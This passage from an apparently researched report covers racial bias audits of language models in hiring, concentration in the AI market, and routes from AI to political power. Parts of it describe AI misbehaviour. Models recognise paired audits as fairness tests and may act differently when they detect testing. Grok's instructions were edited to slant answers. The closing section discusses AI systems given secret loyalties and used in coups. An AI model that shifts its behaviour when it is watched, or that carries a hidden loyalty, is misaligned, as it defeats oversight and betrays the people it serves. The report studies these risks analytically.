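Researchers have been slower to apply the same methods to other decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients. Earlier research on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. To see whether this held elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rate each case from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision and rank four cases.

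None of the 36 planned comparisons between White names and those of other groups remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about two in 36 would normally look significant by chance. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Black names were rated about 0.05 points higher on the 5-point scale, which could be a much weaker version of the pattern Gao found.

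The evidence for equal treatment is weaker outside hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran collected extra data on job rankings and could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the aid study, but they couldn't do so for rankings of borrowers or patients. They also had only 12 basic cases for each kind of decision, all invented. Even so, the triage result is worth weighing against the medical word tests by Jia's team, in which all ten models showed bias.

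The study also exposed a problem with paired tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four copies of one application under different names, it ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. They gave the same answer when the copies differed only in a hobby. When the applications varied in quality as well as name, the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. A test that is easy to recognise may therefore measure how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. Gao's design avoids the most obvious clue by showing each model only one applicant at a time.

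The models slightly favoured the first applicant listed, the opposite of the order effect in Roy's study. Changing the instructions at first seemed to produce a large racial gap, but Black and White names had ended up on applications of different quality. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

In medicine and lending, a system must predict accurately as well as treat names equally. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites a study of an earlier neural network that estimated patients' opioid risk from their records and was less accurate for Black patients. Gao and colleagues cite research on credit in which machine learning improved predictions overall but widened the differences between racial groups. Neither system was a modern chat model, but both harms could occur in one. A paired test would miss them because it doesn't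 compare predictions with what happened to real patients or borrowers.

### Does a human reviewer correct the model?

Employers often present a model's output as advice to a person who makes the decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They then tested how much protection human review offers.

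They recruited 575 people online, of whom 528 provided usable data, and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men with good qualifications, and two were equally qualified men who were all Black, all Asian or all Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could measure how often the White applicants were in the majority. The researchers made up the AI's advice and controlled how biased it was. For high-status jobs, the results were:

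| Advice from the simulated AI | Chance that most of those chosen were White |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Favoured neither group | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White applicants | 75% |
| Recommended only White applicants | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% |

People given moderately biased advice reproduced the bias almost exactly. They followed completely one-sided advice slightly less closely, but still about 90% of the time. In some conditions, the advice influenced even people who considered it poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand appeared to shift some choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

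The 90% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often recruiters follow AI advice. Most participants weren't experienced recruiters, and because the four main applicants were equally good, following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter who could see that the AI had passed over a better candidate might well object. The completely one-sided advice was also far more biased than the chat models in Gao's audit. The moderate advice is more realistic, since Wilson and colleagues based it on the behaviour of text-matching models, and people didn't correct its bias at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a human reviewer can't be relied on to remove a bias when the applicants look equally good. By the same logic, a reviewer wouldn't undo a model's preference for women or Black applicants either.

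### How little is known about real hiring

All of these audits are simulations in which the models mostly read tidy, invented résumés under short instructions written by researchers. An employer's system can create or remove gaps between groups when it extracts the text badly, adds its own rules, combines several programs or passes only the top few applicants to a recruiter.

Observations of deployed systems are much rarer. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan knew of no independent audit of race or gender bias in résumé-screening products. One earlier audit, done with a vendor's cooperation, found no unequal impact, but its assumptions made the result hard to generalise. Another found that commercial products gave unstable results, but it didn't cover race or gender. Castleman and colleagues could only guess how many organisations use general-purpose models without adapting them, because businesses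 keep this secret. A lawsuit against Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, may bring some of the missing evidence into court.

Researchers could learn more without a company's permission by repeating Kline's experiment, sending matched applications to real employers. This would test the software and the recruiters together, and it would measure whether applicants get called back, which is the outcome they care about. It would be slow, would waste some recruiters' time and wouldn't show which part of the process caused a gap. To find the cause, researchers would also need employers' records of who applied, how the software scored them and whom the recruiter chose.

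### What the reversal means

Recent chat models judging names on résumés usually show either no clear gap or a small preference for women and Black applicants, although the penalty for Black men in An's study is an important exception. These results mostly contradict the simplest form of the bias claim, which is that a model trained on text from an unequal society will prefer the people that society already prefers. However, the text-matching results show that the older pattern of favoring those people can survive in products that use a different kind of model.

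A preference for a disadvantaged group still treats individual applicants unequally, and Gao and colleagues rightly don't present it as a success. The preference is also unreliable as compensation, because nobody chose its size, it varies between models, and it could disappear or reverse in the next version. Models may develop other preferences with no obvious human source. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago in which models filling 40 positions developed new stereotypes.

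The reversal appears in models from many companies, so it probably has a common cause, most likely similar post-training methods. If so, developers have more control over these gaps than they would if models simply mirrored the web. They also bear more responsibility for the gaps that remain, especially if many employers use the same model.

Most of the inequality in hiring comes through differences other than names. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered", men's more often contained words like "repaired" and "competed", and these differences were related to who got hired. People also differ in the schools they could afford, the internships they could take unpaid and the years they spent looking after relatives. Paired tests are designed to hold all of this constant. A model that rejected everyone who had taken five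 years off to raise children would pass a paired test for gender, as long as it rejected the few fathers who had done so as readily as the mothers.

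## Does building language models concentrate economic power?

Many employers might end up screening applicants with the same model partly because few companies can afford to build a good one. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the costs of producing language models favour a few very large companies, although the market they observed was fiercely competitive. Newer figures are also mixed, with some suggesting concentration and others competition, depending on which customers and which part of the supply chain they cover.

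### Why size pays

Suppose a model costs $130 million to train and one cent per answer to run. Those are roughly the figures Korinek and Vipra cite for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra and for a 1,000-token answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Then

average cost of an answer = $130 million / number of answers + $0.01.

A developer that sells a billion answers has an average cost of 14 cents per answer, while one that sells 100 billion has an average cost of 1.13 cents. The larger developer could make a profit charging two cents, a price at which the smaller one would lose 12 cents on every answer. The same model can also copyedit, plan holidays and find errors in code, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

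The cost advantage of producing more answers shrinks at very high volumes. A developer that went from 100 billion answers to 200 billion would save less than a tenth of a cent on each, so a market with costs like these can support several large developers but few small ones.

Rising training costs can force even large developers out of the market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models roughly tripled every year. At that rate, spending would rise from $130 million in 2023 to about $350 billion in 2030. Each increase reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

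A newcomer with enough money still needs chips, data and skilled staff. One bank estimated that in early 2024 Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Google can train on material from YouTube, and Meta on material from Facebook and Instagram, while a growing number of websites block other developers' crawlers. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so newcomers have to pay extra to attract them.

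### How the market could tip

In many digital markets of the early 2000s, numerous competitors lost money for years until most gave up, and the one or few that survived had the power to raise prices. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra compared the forces behind tipping with those in the market for language models and found that they only partly match.

Economies of scale are about as strong for language models as for social networks. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people join, are much weaker for language models. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up, whereas a social network is useless to someone with no friends on it. Developers can train models on customers' conversations, but this isn't the main source of improvement. If each extra batch of data helps less than the last, smaller rivals can catch up, but people tend to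 stick with the product they tried first out of habit.

Language models also give the leading developer an advantage that the older platforms lacked. It can use its better model to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. In 2024, Google reported that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. The leader could keep widening its lead if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

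Companies that are already powerful in neighbouring markets could also extend that power into language models. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud service, trains models and puts them into Gmail. Such vertical integration can lower prices, because a chip maker, a cloud provider and a model developer no longer each add a profit margin. But it also lets a company withhold what its rivals need. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models of its own, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. That year Microsoft also weakened a smaller developer, Inflection AI, without a formal takeover by hiring its founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

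### Competition up to 2024

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. The ranking came from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The gap in points between two models, Δ, gives the chance that people prefer the higher-ranked one:

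P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

Prices also fell. OpenAI cut its price for generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that leading developers were charging barely more than their running costs. Sellers of nearly identical products often undercut one another like this. But a developer that charges only the one cent it costs to run the model recovers none of the $130 million spent on training it. Developers can sustain such prices only while investors fund the losses, so one would also expect fierce competition before a few firms come to dominate a market.

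### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. If five companies have 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of a market, then

HHI = 40² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750.

Squaring gives large companies most of the weight, so the leader contributes more than half of the total here. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about 3.6. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and before 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

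Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model usage on one platform | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three together | 2,030 | 4.9 |
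| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and packaging joins the two. Lithography machines print the circuits. By this measure, concentration rises steadily from the models to the equipment needed to make their chips. Akimitsu argues that critics and regulators have therefore focused on the wrong end of the chain.

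The argument is strong for hardware. A chip maker that can't get ASML's machines has no other supplier. ASML's monopoly is older than ChatGPT, so demand for language models didn't create it, but that demand has made ASML's position more valuable.

Akimitsu also calculated the index for minerals, using countries' shares instead of companies'. Gallium, a metal used in chips, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99% of it. Chinese producers could still compete with one another, so this score isn't comparable with ASML's. Concentration in one country matters because its government can stop exports, as China did for gallium bound for the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that the main danger is a loss of supply. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only 0.1% to that cost, but a manufacturer that can't get the input can't make the chip.

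The figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among hundreds of models and switch between them easily, so its customers are the kind of people one would expect to shop around. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT on their phones and companies that buy directly from Anthropic.

### Who has the customers

Consumer chatbots look far more concentrated. ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival reached 10%, according to an estimate by the marketing company Graphite reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). ChatGPT's share alone adds about 6,560 to the index. The other five bring the total to between roughly 6,600 and 6,750, depending on how they divide the rest, which is equivalent to a market of about one and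 a half equal-sized companies. The estimate leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's assistants, so ChatGPT's share of the whole market must be lower.

Other counts are much lower. Hale (2026) reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini (*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Constantin (2026) reported that in July the traffic-measurement company Similarweb described a fragmenting market (*AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*).

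Such differences arise partly because some counts include only websites. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* found that counting mobile apps made measured AI use four to five times as large. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) concludes that Gemini took most of the web share ChatGPT lost, but Meta AI and Claude were the fastest growing on American phones.

Market share also depends on how use is measured. Suppose everyone opens ChatGPT five times a month and Gemini once. ChatGPT has 83% of the sessions but only 50% of the users, because each service counts every person once. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts unique visitors, while Graphite counts sessions. Sessions are a better measure of habit and attention, and user counts are a better measure of how many people already have an alternative. ChatGPT still appears to be the largest by both measures,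 but a person who uses two chatbots can leave one more easily than the 81% figure implies.

A different company leads in business spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates how companies divide their spending on programming interfaces to models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these figures.

| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
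| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |
| HHI of the three named suppliers | 2,770 | 4,067 |

The small suppliers would add at most 144 points to the first total and 25 to the second. On these estimates, the market was already highly concentrated and became much more so within a year, going from the equivalent of about three and a half companies to two and a half. The second total is more than three times the score Akimitsu found on OpenRouter, and is probably a better guide to how spending is divided.

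Model developers are also taking a larger share of the market for products built on models. By Menlo's figures, their own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. By these figures, the developers' share of the market rose from a little under a quarter to about 70%, though Menlo presents the growth as evidence that independent companies can grow alongside the developers. Independent sellers of coding tools often have to buy models from the companies they compete with, which is the kind of vertical integration Korinek and Vipra worried about.

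### Are the barriers falling?

A newcomer can now match an older model for far less money than its original developer spent building it. Catching up with the newest models is harder, and the evidence on it is mixed.

Language model prices are still falling. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software to American businesses, and finds that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a single month. Kharazian expects new entrants to push it down faster. The average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so the drop doesn't mean that every supplier cut its prices by 21%.

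Chinese developers have created much of the downward pressure on prices by releasing open-weight models, which other companies can run and sell without paying for the original training. Akimitsu reports that such models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in one database, and American organisations released 68. Many companies therefore compete, but almost all are in China or the United States.

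Businesses still pay heavily for closed models. Menlo estimates that open models had 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, so businesses paid roughly five and a half times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. Some of that gap probably reflects better performance, and some may reflect security concerns or the convenience of a contract with a large supplier. Open models seem to restrain prices for routine work more than prices for the best models.

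Competitors also can't count on free models for ever. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising and had started too late to compete at the top. The Llama licence also excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. If a developer's reasons for giving models away change, it can keep its next model closed, although it can't take back the ones people have already downloaded.

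Better training methods might lower the barriers further. Korinek and Vipra observe that talented engineers can cut a developer's computing costs by making training more efficient. The developer could then build an equally good model for less, or spend the savings on a bigger one.

But developers also need computing power to discover better methods. Korinek and Vipra note that published training costs usually cover only the final run, not the experiments before it. A method that makes training ten times cheaper helps everyone if its inventor publishes it, but gives the inventor another advantage over newcomers if it stays secret. Leading developers have shared much less of their research since ChatGPT appeared.

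In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four possible futures that differ in how much it costs to build a competitive model and how easily one model can replace another.

| | Cheap to build | Expensive to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models are interchangeable | Models become like generic medicines, and applications earn more of the money | Models become like crude oil, with a few very large producers |
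| Models are not interchangeable | Different companies lead in different specialised fields | A few giants dominate and earn high profits |

Gahntz is a fellow at Mozilla, which has campaigned against the dominance of large technology companies. Gahntz argues that only the last of these futures would justify the leading developers' current valuations. The price premium for closed models suggests that the best ones aren't yet interchangeable, while older and simpler models already resemble generic medicines. Gahntz expects the suppliers of chips and computing power to do well in all four futures, which agrees with Akimitsu's measurements. If that is right, open models alone probably won't spread the wealth.

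### Concentration is not the same as market power

A company has market power if it can raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers. A high HHI doesn't prove that any company in the market can do this. Akimitsu cites several economists who warn against inferring market power from concentration. One of them, Carl Shapiro, points out that concentration can rise because an efficient company wins customers from worse ones. Anthropic's growing share of business spending could be an example.

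The result also depends on where a market's boundaries lie. According to figures in Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. These three shares give an index of 2,470 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as competitors. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the index to 4,810.

*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) suggests using a set of measures of competition instead of a single index. The measures include how easily companies enter and grow, how often the leaders change, how easily customers switch, and who has access to essential inputs.

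On most of these measures, the market for models looks more competitive than its HHI suggests. OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, but by 2026 Anthropic led in business spending on programming interfaces, though the two findings cover slightly different markets. Kharazian found that 6.3% of Ramp's business customers paid SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, in October 2026, up from 4.1% in September.

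Many businesses also have a second supplier already. In Ramp's data, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies, which is half of those that paid for AI. A business with two working accounts can move its spending quickly if one supplier raises prices. The largest customers have even more leverage, because 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers.

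Access to inputs is the main exception. Anthropic is a newcomer that became a leading developer, which counts against the idea that the same companies always stay ahead. But its investors include Alphabet and Amazon, which both sell cloud computing. When a new developer succeeds, some of the money still goes to companies that were already powerful, so newcomers may add to the incumbents' wealth even as they take market share from them.

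CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) is more favourable. The consultancy RBB Economics wrote it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association that represents technology companies and opposes much of their regulation. The paper finds that prices are falling sharply, that rivals keep overtaking market leaders and that startups capture most of the new revenue from applications. It concludes that the evidence is consistent with effective competition.

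The first two findings agree with evidence from sources with less at stake. The third depends on who counts as a startup, since the coding tools that grew fastest belong to the model developers. The report's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because falling prices and changing leaders are consistent with both lasting competition and the early, loss-making phase of a market that one or a few firms later dominate. The figures up to 2026 don't show which is happening. A better test would be whether prices stay low once investors stop covering losses.

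### Personal agents as gateways

A personal agent is a program that uses a language model to act for someone, for example by shopping, booking travel or answering email. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released such agents for consumers since mid-2026. Colville worked on a report about personal agents for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

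Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a hotel in Lisbon and it offers two. The other hotels lose the customer without knowing it, and the customer may never learn that a cheaper room was available. If most travellers used the same agent, its owner could charge hotels a high commission or put those that pay most at the top. The owner could also use what it knows about the traveller to help set a higher price. Colville fears that a few companies would become gatekeepers for shopping, news and services in this way, which would also give them political influence.

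Agents could also have the network effects that chatbots lack. Hotels would adapt their booking systems to the agent with the most users, and travellers would choose the agent that can book the most hotels. Even if half of the Ramp customers that buy AI pay two model suppliers, few people will want to train a second personal assistant after the first has spent two years learning their tastes, contacts and passwords, so an established agent would be hard to replace.

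The companies best placed to benefit already own the products an agent needs to use. Colville counts 29 Google products, including Gmail, Maps, Chrome and Android, that Google's assistant can draw on or that steer users towards Google's services. Microsoft has 18. An independent agent would need these companies' permission to access a user's calendar or inbox, and the companies would have a reason to make that difficult.

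Most of this warning is a forecast. Six large companies are competing for the role, the products are only months old, and a user who is unhappy with one agent can still try another. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, reports that only a small share of website visitors still come from AI tools. That suggests these tools aren't yet the main route to the rest of the web, although the measure misses people who get a complete answer from a chatbot and don't visit a website. The warning is plausible mainly because search engines and app stores became gatekeepers in the same way, and because customers would find it harder to leave an agent once they had given it access to their accounts.

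### Writers and data workers

Critics also argue that developers take value from the people who supply their training data. Companies pay the workers who label data and rate answers, often through outsourcing firms, so the dispute there is about wages and conditions. A separate complaint concerns the people whose writing developers collected from the web, most of whom received nothing.

A fair payment for writers is hard to calculate because each one contributes so little. Google trained one model on 1.87 trillion words, according to Korinek and Vipra. If it had divided $1 billion among the writers by word count, the writer of a 100,000-word book would have received about $53. A writer bargaining alone has almost no leverage, but the model could not exist without any writers, so a large group that can withhold its work has a great deal of leverage.

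News publishers have tried to use that leverage. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Licence fees would move some money from developers to publishers, but they could also protect the largest developers from competition, because those developers can afford licences that a newcomer can't and have already trained on much of the text that publishers now want to sell.

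## Can control of language models become political power?

A developer with enough money to buy licences that its rivals can't afford can also pay for lobbyists and election campaigns. Spending is the most visible way for an AI company to gain political power, and the easiest to measure. Companies could also gain it by supplying governments with systems that are hard to replace, by funding the research that informs policy, or by changing the answers their models give.

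### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

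The newer companies are quickly increasing their spending on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a government watchdog. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). For the second quarter, figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to $4.4 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. One count may include payments to outside lobbying firms that the other leaves out.

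These figures measure lobbying effort, but its effect on legislation is much harder to determine. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on, but doesn't show whether the lobbying changed any bill. To find out, researchers would have to compare successive drafts of a bill with what the companies asked for. They have many bills to examine, since POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

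A company can also gain from rules it supports. In the opinion column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that the large AI companies don't need to capture regulation because they originated it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a large developer can easily pay it, but a start-up may close. But companies can also support a rule because they think it is right, so their support alone is weak evidence of self-interest. Stronger evidence would be a company opposing exemptions for its smaller rivals.

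### Campaign money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the money came through two rival networks. Leading the Future favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, and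 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total a little lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't get a clearly friendlier candidate. It may still have frightened other state legislators, though an election result can't show that.

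In November its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Fortune (2026) had concluded in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending.

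An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu gives Leading the Future a more flattering record, reporting that 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed by then had won their primaries. A committee that backs favourites will usually win, so this is weak evidence that money changed the results. Backing favourites can still make sense for a donor, because a politician in a safe seat votes on AI bills and knows who could pay for a challenger next time. The same article points to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent $200 million in 2024. Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law in 2025, although the White House also wanted it.

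By June, groups that favour stricter rules had provided nearly $28 million of the roughly $50 million spent by the AI super PACs, according to Fortune. A campaigner for AI regulation quoted by POGO is therefore wrong, at least about the super PACs, to complain that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes only about 12% of corporate election spending, $60 million of $517 million, to technology and AI companies. Still, when two groups of AI executives and investors finance both sides of a debate, people with other priorities, such as discrimination or wages, may find it harder to be heard.

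### Governments as customers

A government that runs its offices, police or armed forces on one company's models may find it hard to refuse that company's terms. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) lists such dependence among the ways AI could concentrate power, and describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department.

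The case only partly fits the theory. A private company tried to limit what an elected government could do, but the government punished it and found another supplier. People can cite the dispute whether they mainly fear unaccountable companies or an unaccountable state.

Some governments are paying for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under national control. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* warns that this money may strengthen the existing suppliers. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips, for example, would free a country from American cloud companies but not from Nvidia. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues more broadly that AI firms are reshaping institutions and infrastructure that public life depends on. Both make a reasonable case, but the mechanisms they describe still need to be measured. The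 most useful figures would be the time and cost of moving a tax office or a hospital to another model, and few governments publish them.

### Who pays for AI research

Governments need independent experts to check what companies tell them, but AI research has moved increasingly into companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which uses the broader category of notable models, found that companies produced nearly 90% of them in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities remained the main source of highly cited papers.

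Companies therefore dominate the building of models much more than the study of them. But university researchers may need a company's computing power, access to its models or a later job there, and each of these gives them a reason to choose questions the company won't mind. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI ethics researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

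Funding research gives a company an opportunity to influence it, and Google's dispute with Gebru shows that a company may use that opportunity. Industry money clearly doesn't silence all criticism, since Gebru wrote hers while Google employed her, and teams at DeepMind and Google produced two of the most widely used lists of harms from AI. But it may steer critics towards faults that a company can fix, such as stereotypes, and away from the company's size. The 2024 paper *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* offers some support for this, citing research which found that the values in the most cited AI papers generally favour centralised power. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to compare both the questions that company-funded and independent teams choose and the conclusions they reach.

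### Changing a model's answers

The owner of a chatbot can change its answers for every user at once, often by editing the instructions that the program adds to each conversation. The clearest examples come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI put into the social network X.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and began publishing Grok's instructions. In July, xAI added a line to the published instructions encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler.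 xAI deleted the line and apologised, blamed a code update that had left old instructions active for 16 hours, and changed the system again.

These incidents show that one person with the right access can change a political message to millions of people within hours, though they don't prove that Musk ordered any particular answer. Users noticed because the results were so crude. A slight slant introduced in post-training would be harder to detect because no single sentence would reveal it.

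Experiments suggest that such a slant could change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and the opinions they reported afterwards moved towards that side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had a model argue for Kamala Harris in conversations with likely Trump voters before the 2024 American election. These voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

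In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much larger series of experiments, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Post-training models for persuasion made them considerably more persuasive but less accurate. In both Lin's and Hackenburg's experiments, though, people had agreed to discuss politics with a machine. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives it no such chance to argue politics, and may hear the opposite view from friends or a rival chatbot the same day. The experiments show that models can persuade people, but not how much a model's owner could shift a real election.

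### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need the consent of fewer people.

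They describe three dangers. The leader of a country or company could deploy AI systems openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that those sold to an army or ministry later serve whoever trained them. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone could respond. The third danger becomes more plausible if AI systems automate AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

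In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that control of language models could become political power. They estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's, and expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Courts, elections and parliaments wouldn't speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow experiments would hold some fields back.

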